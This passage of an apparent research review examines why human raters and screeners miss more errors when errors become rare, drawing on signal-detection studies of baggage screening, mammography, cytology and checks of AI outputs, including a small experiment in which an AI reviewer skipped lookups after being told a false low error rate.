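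People also take time to learn how common something is. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi and colleagues, 2019), observers sorted tilted ellipses into two categories whose frequencies changed without warning every 80 to 120 trials. They told the categories apart with a d′ of about 1.5 and received feedback after every answer. Their behaviour fitted a running average of recent items with a pull towards equal odds, although a more elaborate model in which observers held mistaken beliefs about the task fitted as well. Such a pull would matter a lot when errors are rare. A rater with a d′ of 2 who considered misses and false alarms equally bad, and who treated an error rate of 1% as if it were 5%, would miss 68% of errors, whereas an ideal rater would miss 90%. But the experiment did not test rates this low, as its rarest category appeared 20% of the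 time.

*Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* notes that people often underuse a written summary of how common each category is, but are more sensitive to frequencies they experience themselves. A notice that a new model errs 1% of the time may therefore change a rater's behaviour less than weeks of reading correct answers. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* found that people's criteria fell further short of the best one when the images had less contrast, and that autistic and non-autistic participants did not differ in this. The formula gives a larger shift when evidence is weak, so raters may fall further short of it if a better model's errors are also harder to see.

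People may under-adjust partly because they follow a different rule. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) suggests that observers try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. They would then reject as many outputs as are wrong. Under this rule, the miss rate still rises as errors become rarer, but by less than it would with the best cut-off. With a d′ of 2, it rises from 29% when 20% of outputs are wrong to 68% when 1% are, while with the best cut-off it rises from 38% to 90%.

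This doesn't settle whether people in the best-known experiments missed too many targets. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, their miss rate of 30% at 1% prevalence would be right for someone with a d′ of about 3.6. It would be too low for someone less skilled, and too high for someone who was more skilled or cared more about misses.

### When checking takes time

Raters decide how long to look as well as whether to accept, but the best cut-off is calculated as if they already had all the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the choice of how long to look with a result from search theory, which naval analysts developed in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find such an error. Repairing an error the rater finds takes R minutes, while a missed error uses up D minutes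 later, often of somebody else's time.

The checker should continue as long as another minute is likely to save more than a minute. After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error that the checker has not found is p·e^(−V/κ). Another minute finds it with a probability of about 1/κ of that, and finding it saves D − R minutes. The checker should therefore stop when:

p·e^(−V/κ) = κ/(D − R)

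The left side is the share of drafts that leave the checker with an error still in them, and the right side does not contain the error rate. A checker who knows the error rate and stops at the best moment will therefore let errors through at the same rate however good the model is. Once the model's error rate falls below κ/(D − R), checking no longer pays. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error costs 10 hours, which puts the threshold at 0.85%. The formula then gives:

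| Error rate | Best checking time per draft | Miss rate | Errors let through per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

Above the threshold, the miss rate is inversely proportional to the error rate. A better AI model therefore saves the checker time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach the user until it is good enough to use unchecked. Under these assumptions, the shorter searches that psychologists call early quitting are a reasonable use of time.

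The share let through stays exactly constant only under certain assumptions, including at most one error per draft, no false alarms and a steady chance of finding the error. If the checker stops at the first error instead of reading for a fixed time, the share rises slightly as the model improves, from 0.60% at an error rate of 30% to 0.84% at 2%. The threshold depends less on these assumptions, since other models of checking also produce one. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), verifying an answer is better than trusting it only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds the cost of verification divided by the damage from relying on a wrong answer. *Queue & AI* (2026) finds that the best review effort is zero below a certain risk, and that this risk level rises when reviewers are busier. A sensible reviewer under time pressure would therefore accept unread some drafts that they would otherwise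 have read.

A policy that is sound for the rater may still be bad for the user, because the rater spends the time checking while someone else usually bears the harm of a missed error. A rater who counts only part of that harm will use too high a threshold and stop too soon. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds that each further step of verification takes more effort than the last, because obvious errors turn up early and the rest may require recalculation or an expert. If a better model mostly eliminates the obvious errors, κ will rise, and even an ideal checker will miss errors at a higher rate.

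### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

The policy also depends on knowing how often the AI errs. In Lijo's model, a checker who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors come back. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so when the rate is uncertain, checking too much wastes less time than checking too little.

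Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked one-page briefs with nine financial figures for three companies, drawn from filings made after its training data was collected. Some briefs had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

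When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it did roughly what its instructions implied. At 2% it usually checked nothing, at 5% it checked everything in about half of the briefs, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. Lijo then gave it 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of them and let a wrong figure through in 9 (22.5%), compared with none when it was told the true rate. Only 12 of the 40 briefs contained an error, so it missed three quarters of the errors. Advice to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 further reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified but still checked nothing.

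The reviewer's misses all came from figures it had not looked up, so its standard of evidence had not changed. Its decision not to check was also reasonable, because it had been told that the error rate was 3%, which is below the break-even rate for checking.

This experiment provides little evidence about people. It used one AI model, whose instructions stated the costs, and people rarely know them so precisely. It also did not test rare errors, since no brief at the 2% rate contained an error and only one at the 5% rate did. Nine lookups always found the error, so the predicted constant flow of missed errors could not appear.

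Whether accepting more is right depends heavily on the stated error rate, which takes a lot of checking to establish. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold in the earlier example, a checker would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

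## The view that the effect depends on feedback and may reverse without it

Few raters see the results of such an audit, and they seldom learn whether a particular judgment was right. Raters are needed because nobody already has the right answer for every output. In many prevalence experiments, by contrast, observers learn after each answer whether they were correct. Without this feedback, the rise in misses often shrinks or disappears. In some tasks, people even shift the other way and count more borderline cases as targets when clear ones become rare. Psychologists call this "prevalence-induced concept change". If raters behave like this, they will judge a better model more harshly.

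### Dots, faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue, without giving them feedback. The colours ran from very purple to very blue, and half of the dots initially came from the blue half of the range. After 200 dots, that share fell for some students to 40%, then 28%, 16% and finally 6%. By the end, these students were calling mid-range dots blue that they had not called blue at the start. Students who saw 50% blue dots throughout hardly changed their judgments.

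The shift was hard to prevent. It appeared when the share of blue dots fell abruptly, and when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would become less common. Asking people to judge the same colour the same way each time did not reduce it. When the experimenters added a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people, the shift still appeared, but the statistical term that measures it was about 30% smaller than for people with neither the instruction nor the bonus. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer mid-range dots blue.

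The same thing happened with 800 computer-generated faces. When the share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6%, people began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In the last experiment, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. This experiment is the most like a rater's job, because the students read text at their own pace and then approved or rejected it.

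There is no correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue, so Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or the criterion. Similarly, a reviewer who becomes stricter about ambiguous proposals has not necessarily made a mistake, whereas a rater who marks a true statement as false has made one.

### Both shifts in one task

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) gave the same people the dot task with and without feedback. Each of the 51 people in the analysis judged 600 dots in each condition, and the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. To give feedback, the experimenters treated one half of the colour range as blue.

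When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback, rejecting even some of the bluest, and more dots blue without it. The criterion moved in opposite directions in the two conditions, while sensitivity stayed about the same. A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave the same result when the session without feedback came first. When the session with feedback came first, people kept the conservative criterion they had learned, and their concept did not expand.

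Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep behaving as they did before, but that feedback changes how they judge whether they are doing so. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion judges 100 dots. When half are blue, the observer answers "blue" 50 times and makes 8 misses and 8 false alarms. If only 10% are blue and the criterion doesn't change, the observer answers "blue" 23 times and makes 2 misses and 14 false alarms. Without feedback, the observer notices only that they are saying "blue" about half as often, and may conclude that they have become too strict. An observer who gets feedback sees that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and becomes stricter to avoid them.

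### Faces, roads, blood cells and skin

Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, later looked for the same pattern in a more realistic task, deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger. Rare mismatches led to more misses only when people received feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, describe the result without feedback as a small reversal, with fewer misses and more false alarms. They also cite two other face-matching studies without feedback, one of which found a liberal shift and the other no significant change.

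Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard. With feedback after every clip, drivers missed 18.2% of hazards when half the clips contained one and 39.7% when 4% did. Without feedback after each clip, drivers missed 23.6% and 26.6% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only 16 drivers took part in each version, and those in the second version still saw their overall accuracy after every 60 clips.

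Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the same answers using 48 other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip looked. They estimated how dangerous a clip had to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, for people to report a hazard half the time. When hazards were rare, this threshold rose by 0.30 with feedback and by 0.13 without it, and both rises were significant. The study therefore found a smaller effect without feedback, although Caruso and colleagues cite it as showing the effect only with feedback.

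In the study of blood cells, 25 novices and 21 people with medical laboratory experience looked for blasts, abnormal white cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more conservative when blasts became rarer, and the novices changed more. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected judgments from 803 users of an image-labelling app, who decided whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. With feedback, they too became more conservative when melanomas were rarer. The table shows the criterion without feedback in the three medical and driving studies. The blood-cell figures are for people who had not yet done the version with feedback.

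| Task without feedback | Fall in prevalence | Criterion before and after | Low-prevalence effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road hazards | 50% to 4% | 0.33 to 0.46 | Not significant at first, small but significant on reanalysis |
| Blood cells, novices | 50% to 20% | 0.04 to −0.09 | Vanished |
| Blood cells, professionals | 50% to 20% | 0.37 to 0.31 | Vanished |
| Skin lesions | 50% to 20% | 0.34 to 0.31 | Vanished |

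None of these tasks produced a significant reversal. The blood-cell groups were too small to rule one out, but the skin study was large enough that a sizeable reversal would probably have shown up. So the evidence for a reversal comes mainly from tasks involving colours, shapes, threatening faces and ethical judgments, with weaker support from face matching. Most of those tasks lack a clear standard for what counts as a target.

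A recent search experiment by Cox falls in between. People looked for a T among Ls, and the T was present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 participants who got feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner when targets were rare. The 98 who got no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search times, but they gave more false alarms when targets were rare. A rater who responded like the second group would reject more correct outputs without catching more of the wrong ones.

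### How much feedback matters across studies

In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion shift was 0.97 larger with feedback after every item (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86), in the same standardised units as the average shift of 1.80. The comparison uses 56 effects from 28 publications, but the interval is wide, and studies with and without feedback may differ in other ways too. Feedback after a block of items had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication, so it is too early to conclude that delayed feedback doesn't affect the shift.

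The meta-analysis supports a smaller effect without feedback, not a reversal. If feedback adds about 0.97 to a conservative shift that averages 1.80 across studies with and without it, then studies without feedback should still average a shift of at least about 0.8. Becker and colleagues also found slightly more misses when targets were rare, in a task where observers watched drifting letters without feedback. The reversal therefore seems more typical of judging single items than of searching for targets. Many raters have to do both, because they must find a doubtful claim in a long answer and then decide whether it is bad enough to reject.

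### Learning the base rate or doubting one's concept

One explanation is that feedback teaches people the base rate, or how common targets are. Someone who mostly answers "absent" and keeps hearing "correct" can work out that targets are rare, and will then demand more evidence before reporting one. The after-effects of feedback fit this account. In Wolfe's study, people were more conservative on a set of 80 images after completing 80 with feedback and few melanomas, and more liberal after a set with feedback and many melanomas. The effect persisted when more than two hours separated the sets, while sets without feedback had no clear effect on the next.

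A simple computer model shows the same tendency. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor used correct labels to train a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare during training. When tested with that category still rare, the network recognised only 61% of its members but all members of the common category. Training on correct labels was enough to make the network miss rare items, and it never expanded the rare category as people do.

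Learning the base rate explains why people become conservative with feedback, but not why they become liberal without it, because someone who doesn't know that targets have become rarer should carry on as before. The other explanation is that people lose confidence in their idea of the target. They expect more blue dots than they see, so they suspect that their standard for blue is too narrow. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, tested this with 81 people who sorted cartoon characters by shape and rated their own confidence. People who were more confident before targets became rare were less likely to give false alarms afterwards. This supports the explanation, but the confident people may simply have been better at the task.

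Lost confidence is a harder explanation to apply when people were warned that blue dots would become less common. They had no reason to doubt themselves when it happened, yet their concept of blue still expanded. Albrecht and Spektor discuss an older account, range-frequency theory, that avoids this problem. It holds that people judge an item by its position among those they have recently seen. After a long run of purple dots, a mid-range dot is one of the bluest they have seen recently, so it looks blue whatever they know about the mix. However, Albrecht and Spektor also note that concept expansion seems to affect judgments of women's body size but not men's, which would be odd if expansion depended only on how often each item appears.

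Base-rate learning therefore explains the conservative shift well, but the cause of concept expansion is unsettled. If the cause is lost confidence, a clear written definition of an error, with examples, should keep raters' standards stable. If raters compare each output with recent ones, they would also need to review the old examples from time to time.

### Other ways to learn the error rate

Raters can learn that a model rarely errs without anyone marking their work. They may know its reputation, read its benchmark scores or receive instructions that mention its error rate. This is a serious objection to the view that the effect depends on feedback, because in another study of blood cells, people who received no feedback became more conservative when the experimenters told them the prevalence. The professionals in the later study were also conservative before they received any feedback.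 Lyu and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have brought this tendency from work in which abnormal cells are rare.

Telling people vaguely that targets will be rare seems to affect them less than giving them a figure. The drivers in the road study knew that hazards would be "relatively rare", yet without feedback they showed little of the effect. The students who heard that blue dots would become less common even showed the opposite effect. Most raters' knowledge of a model's error rate is probably closer to these hints than to a stated percentage. Benchmark scores measure performance on other questions, and if an employer sends only doubtful outputs for checking, the ones raters see may be harder than average.

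Raters can also estimate the error rate from their own judgments, if they trust those judgments. Someone who checks sums with a calculator will soon notice that nearly all of them are right, but there is no such check for judging whether an essay is insightful. So when a model improves, people who check facts or calculations are more likely to become lenient, while people who judge style or helpfulness are more likely to raise their standards.

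A third possibility is that raters don't adjust at all. In the blood-cell study, novices first completed a session with feedback and few blasts, then began one without feedback in which half the cells were blasts. They stayed as conservative as before, with an average criterion of about 0.9. A rater who learned the job on an older model may likewise keep the standard that suited that model.

### When the obvious errors disappear

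Suppose a better model no longer makes glaring mistakes, such as answering the wrong question, but still sometimes gives a wrong date. A rater who has learned that errors are rare will tend to approve a date they are unsure about. A rater whose concept of an error has expanded will be more likely to reject it, but may also reject correct answers for clumsy phrasing or missing details that they used to overlook.

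The figures below show how much these outcomes could differ for the rater in the opening example, who has a d′ of 2. When 200 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, this rater rejected 296. Now only 10 of 1,000 are wrong. The last row is an extreme case, in which the rater lowers the cut-off until they reject as many outputs as before.

| What the rater does | Wrong outputs rejected, of 10 | Correct outputs rejected, of 990 | Total rejected |
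|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the cut-off | 7 | 69 | 76 |
| Keeps the old cut-off | 8 | 158 | 166 |
| Lowers the cut-off | 9 | 287 | 296 |

In the last case, the model's rejection rate would be no lower, even though the model now makes a twentieth as many errors. Training on these judgments would also penalise many acceptable outputs. But the rater would catch a larger share of the remaining errors.

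The experiments may understate concept expansion in raters, because they made clear targets rarer but did not remove them. Albrecht and Spektor cite later work by Levari in which concept expansion shrank or disappeared when the rare category came to include more extreme examples. With a better model, the worst outputs instead become milder, so small faults may look larger by comparison.

An employer could find out which way raters' standards have shifted by mixing the same borderline outputs into their work before and after the switch to a better model. If raters reject fewer of these outputs after the switch, they have become more lenient, and if they reject more, their concept of an error has expanded.

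## Whether trained screeners miss rare targets: baggage, mammograms and cervical smears

Most of the people in these experiments were students or other volunteers, who had little to lose by missing a target. Airport officers, cytologists and radiologists are trained to recognise their targets and know that someone could die if they miss one. If the low-prevalence effect came from inexperience or indifference, it should be weak among them.

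### Professionals also miss more

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had 125 newly trained officers search simulated bags in five blocks. Half the bags in the fourth block held a threat, compared with at most 5% in each of the others. The officers were better at spotting threats in the fourth block. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin) describes how the improvement carried over when threats became rare again.

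The fourth block was also the only one in which officers learned whether each answer was right, and every officer did it at the same point in the sequence. Feedback and practice may therefore have contributed to the improvement.

Cytologists, who examine cells for signs of disease, showed a similar pattern. In *Prevalence of abnormalities influences cytologists' error rates in screening for cervical cancer* (2011), Evans, Tambouret and colleagues had two groups of cytologists, in Boston and South Wales, judge photographs of cells. The photographs showed an abnormality either 50% of the time or only 2% to 5% of the time. The table compares the cytologists' miss rates with those of the radiologists described below and the volunteers in the best-known search experiment.

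| Observers | Prevalence | Miss rate, common targets | Miss rate, rare targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cytologists, Boston | 50% and 2–5% | 17% | 30% |
| Cytologists, South Wales | 50% and 2–5% | 27% | 42% |
| Radiologists, mammograms | 50% and about 1% | 12% | 30% |
| Volunteers, pictures of tools | 50% and 1% | 7% | 30% |

The miss rate rose by 13 to 18 percentage points among the professionals and by 23 among the volunteers. The groups looked at different images, and the professionals missed more of the common targets to begin with, so the smaller rise among the professionals doesn't show that training reduces the effect.

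### Cancers hidden in ordinary clinical work

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested 14 specialist radiologists during their normal work at a clinic. The radiologists had 5 to 30 years' experience and had agreed to take part. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms to the queue under invented names. Fifty contained a cancer, and 50 came from women who stayed free of it for at least two more years. Each case went to one radiologist. The additions raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case.

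Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas radiologists in the clinic had missed 30% of the same ones. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

Each of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six. If six radiologists each miss 12% of cancers at random, all six will find a given cancer about 46% of the time. We would therefore expect all six to find about seven of the 15 if the missed cancers were no harder to see than the others.

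The two settings also differed in ways other than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have led to fewer misses. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) found in *The "laboratory" effect* that radiologists read the same mammograms better in the clinic than in the laboratory. Neither point addresses the different consequences of a false alarm. In the laboratory, a false alarm doesn't lead to a healthy woman being called back for more tests, so radiologists may flag more doubtful images there whatever the prevalence.

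A cleaner experiment would be very hard to run. Clinicians would notice at once if a tenth of their patients had cancer. In a laboratory, showing each person 50 cancers at 1% prevalence would require 5,000 mammograms, which would take about 150 hours to read at the speed of the laboratory session.

The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) cites an estimate that radiologists misdiagnose 10–30% of breast cancers at screening, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of the misses. The second estimate is probably too high because it attributes the whole difference between 12% and 30% to prevalence.

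These results also test the view that the effect depends on feedback. Radiologists in a clinic get only partial feedback, yet they missed more cancers there and showed no sign of counting more borderline images as cancer. One possible reason is that they learn from further tests when they have recalled a healthy woman, but may not find out about a cancer they missed until a later screening. Like the people who got feedback on rare blue dots, they would mostly learn about their false alarms, and might become stricter to avoid them.

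### Were the radiologists too strict?

A stricter standard is reasonable when cancer is rare, so a higher miss rate in the clinic is not necessarily a failure. The two pairs of error rates suggest that radiologists using their laboratory standard on 10,000 women, 0.3% of them with cancer, would find about five more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women, or roughly 130 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer. The laboratory standard would be better only if missing a cancer were more than 130 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many patients might well think it is, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* argues that fewer false alarms do not easily make up for more misses.

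In signal detection terms, the error rates correspond to a criterion of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, a shift of 0.44 standard deviations. If each kind of mistake were as serious in the laboratory as in the clinic, the best criterion would shift by roughly three standard deviations between 50% and 1% prevalence. The radiologists shifted far less than that, as people did in the dot experiment with cues about likelihood and points. The radiologists may have under-adjusted, or they may have worried much more about misses when they believed the patients were real. Either way, their miss rate in the clinic does not suggest that they overreacted to rarity.

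### How accuracy can look unchanged

Some radiology experiments appear to contradict these results. In the best known, *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2003), Gur, Rockette and colleagues had doctors read chest images at several levels of prevalence. Prevalence made no significant difference to the doctors' accuracy. The grant summary on Grantome, a research funding database, gives the planned range of prevalence as about 2% to 33%.

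In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues changed only how many nodules (small spots that may be cancer) radiologists expected to find. Twenty-two experienced radiologists, in three groups, read the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen of the X-rays contained nodules. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, one group expected 9 nodules and then 15, another expected 15 and then 22, and the third expected 15 on one reading and was given no number for the other. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the readings.

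Both teams measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. Readers rate how suspicious each image looks, and the curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off on the rating scale. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image has a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

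Only the order of the ratings affects the AUC. Suppose a radiologist rates six images from 0 to 5 and recalls every patient whose image scores 3 or more. When cancer becomes rare, the radiologist rates every image one point lower:

| | Ratings of three cancers | Ratings of three healthy images | AUC | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer common | 5, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
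| Cancer rare | 4, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |

The radiologist now misses a third of the cancers, but the AUC hasn't changed. The rater in the opening example would also have an AUC of 0.92 both before and after errors became rare, although the miss rate nearly doubled. An unchanged AUC means that readers can still tell abnormal images from normal ones, but they may be less willing to call an image abnormal.

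Evans and colleagues report that when Gur's team reanalysed the 2003 study, the confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that would fit a moving criterion. The cytologists in Boston also used a four-point rating scale, and they still missed more at low prevalence. So rating scales do not remove the effect, but an analyst who reduces the ratings to an AUC can overlook it.

Less thorough searching would, however, lower the AUC, because a radiologist who stops searching early gives an unseen cancer the same low rating as a healthy image. If 10% of cancers went unseen and their ratings were no better than chance, an AUC of 0.92 would drop to about 0.88. Gur's flat AUC therefore suggests that readers of chest images did not search much less thoroughly when abnormalities were rare, unless the study was too imprecise to detect a drop of that size.

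The experiments also cover different ranges of prevalence. The odds that an image is abnormal fall by a factor of about 25 between 33% and 2% prevalence, and by a factor of about 100 between 50% and 1%. Reed and colleagues tested a much narrower range. The lowest number they told readers to expect was 9 nodules in 30 images, far above the rates in a clinic, and readers could see whether the number was plausible. Their null result is therefore weak evidence about targets that appear once in 100 images.

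Readers in both experiments also knew they were taking part in research. A radiologist who agrees to read test images has reason to expect many abnormal ones, whatever the actual share. In Evans's clinic, radiologists had consented to the study but could not tell which patients were part of it, so they had good reason to apply their usual standard. Comparing clinic with laboratory may therefore have produced a larger effect than changing prevalence within a single laboratory study would.

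The results probably disagree more because the studies used different measures than because they tested different ranges of prevalence. The cytologists' misses rose at a prevalence of 2% to 5%, which is within the range Gur planned to test. Both results are consistent with a change of criterion.

### Signs of a loss of sensitivity

Some studies of professionals suggest that rarity also reduces their ability to tell targets from everything else. The mammogram results give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If only the criterion had moved, the clinic's 30% miss rate would have come with false alarms on about five of the 50 healthy cases (10%), whereas it actually recalled ten. With so few cases, chance could explain much of the difference, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also interprets these data as a drop in sensitivity.

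Bursts of common targets provide similar evidence. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that a block of frequent targets made the criterion more liberal and increased d′ for both airport officers and cytologists. The criterion stayed more liberal in the low-prevalence trials that followed. When Wolfe and his colleagues tried such bursts on volunteers in 2007, the criterion moved but d′ stayed about the same. The increase in d′ among professionals may mean that they had been searching less thoroughly when targets were rare and that the burst corrected this, or they may have learned from the feedback.

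These changes in d′ may be misleading if the two distributions differ in width. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this with certified airport screeners. They had 31 screeners judge 128 bags, half of which held a prohibited item, and asked them to report threats more readily on some bags than on others. When the screeners reported threats more readily, their d′ fell, although nothing had made the threats harder to see. In a second experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence. The ratings implied that evidence from bags with a threat varied about twice as much as evidence from harmless bags.

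An alternative measure, d_a, allows for this difference:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the evidence from harmless items divided by that of the evidence from targets. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. Sterchi and colleagues found that d_a stayed constant across the two instructions when they set s to 0.6, a value suggested by earlier prevalence experiments.

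With s at 0.6, a screener with a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has the same d_a as one with rates of 70% and 5%, but d′ is 1.9 for the first and about 2.2 for the second. A more conservative criterion therefore inflates d′, which could hide a real loss of sensitivity when targets are rare. For this reason, the near-zero average change in sensitivity that Caruso and colleagues found across studies may understate the loss, at least in baggage searches.

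This bias cannot explain the bursts, because a more liberal criterion should have lowered d′, but d′ rose. It can't explain the mammogram result either, because setting s to 0.6 widens the gap between laboratory and clinic from 0.4 to 0.6, though nobody has shown that this value of s is right for mammograms.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. They therefore collect less evidence before deciding, which may be why they miss more targets. This explanation fits the burst results better than it fits Gur's flat AUC. People may cut their search short in a crowded bag but not on a chest X-ray, or the AUC results may be too imprecise to show the effect.

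### Signs that are rarer than the disease

Any particular sign of breast cancer is rarer than the cancer itself. Cancer is present in about 0.5% of mammograms, but *The ultra-rare-item effect* notes that one sign of possible cancer, a distortion in the structure of breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05%. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see it two or three times at most.

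Mitroff and Biggs studied a baggage-screening game in which some targets were about this rare, and players missed nearly three quarters of them. How often an item appeared accounted for 92% of the variation in detection rates.

Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that half of the bags in the game held a target. Players therefore had no reason to get into the habit of answering "absent", and they found targets often enough to stay alert. Mitroff suggests they missed rare items because they gave low priority to things they seldom saw. An airport officer who keeps finding pocket knives might likewise become worse at finding guns.

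These players were not professionals, and officers who study pictures of rare weapons might do much better. But a professional screener can also find targets regularly and still hardly ever see the most dangerous kind.

### What experience protects against

Training helps people recognise the targets it covers. Sterchi and colleagues found that certified screeners were better at detecting prohibited items they knew from training than new items of the same types, such as an unfamiliar knife. Practice with rare items can therefore reduce misses caused by not knowing what the items look like.

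Experience gives less protection against the effect of rarity. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, bar staff who check identity cards, security staff who control access to sites, and people from neither job looked for mismatches between photographs. All three groups were worse at telling matches from mismatches when mismatches were rare, and the professionals were no better than the others at any prevalence. Prevalence had a small effect on d′, explaining about 1% of the variance, but people also shifted their criterion with prevalence. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in the size of the criterion shift.

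Experience may even contribute to the strict standard. If the professionals in the blood-cell study were conservative because abnormal cells are rare in their work, they would miss more targets even in a set where targets are common.

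## Whether people catch a smaller share of mistakes when an AI makes fewer

People who screen bags or mammograms look for the target themselves, whereas people who check an AI start from its answer and look for mistakes in it. People checking an AI have an extra reason to stop looking, because the AI has apparently done the search already. A few experiments have varied how often an automated system errs and measured how well people cope with its errors, but their results are less consistent than those of the search experiments.

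### Boxes around the wrong letter

The closest test so far is *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024). People recruited online looked at pictures of ten letters on a cloudy background and decided whether one was a perfect T or all were L-like shapes. A blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as a T, but the experimenters placed the boxes themselves, making the "model" right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of pictures. In the main experiment, 208 people each judged 120 pictures at one of these levels. They knew the boxes could be wrong but received no feedback.

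The model made three kinds of error equally often. It left a T unmarked, boxed an L in a picture with no T, or boxed an L when the T was elsewhere in the picture. The last kind reveals little about whether people catch mistakes, because anyone who trusts the box will answer "present" and be right by accident.

A T appeared in 60% of the pictures at every level of model accuracy, so only the model's mistakes became rarer. The experimenters also matched the pictures, which kept the mistakes about equally hard to see. But looking for a T in the pictures without a box became a low-prevalence search as the model improved. The counts of each kind of picture imply that 42% of the pictures without a box contained a T when the model was right half the time, and only 4% did when it was right 95% of the time.

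| Model accuracy | Unmarked pictures that contained a T | Unmarked Ts that people missed | False boxes that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 34% | 6% |
| 80% | 17% | 33% | 3% |
| 90% | 8% | 48% | 11% |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that halving the model's error rate, from 20% to 10%, would have reduced the errors people accepted only from about 24 to 20 per 1,000 pictures. This counts only unmarked Ts and false boxes.

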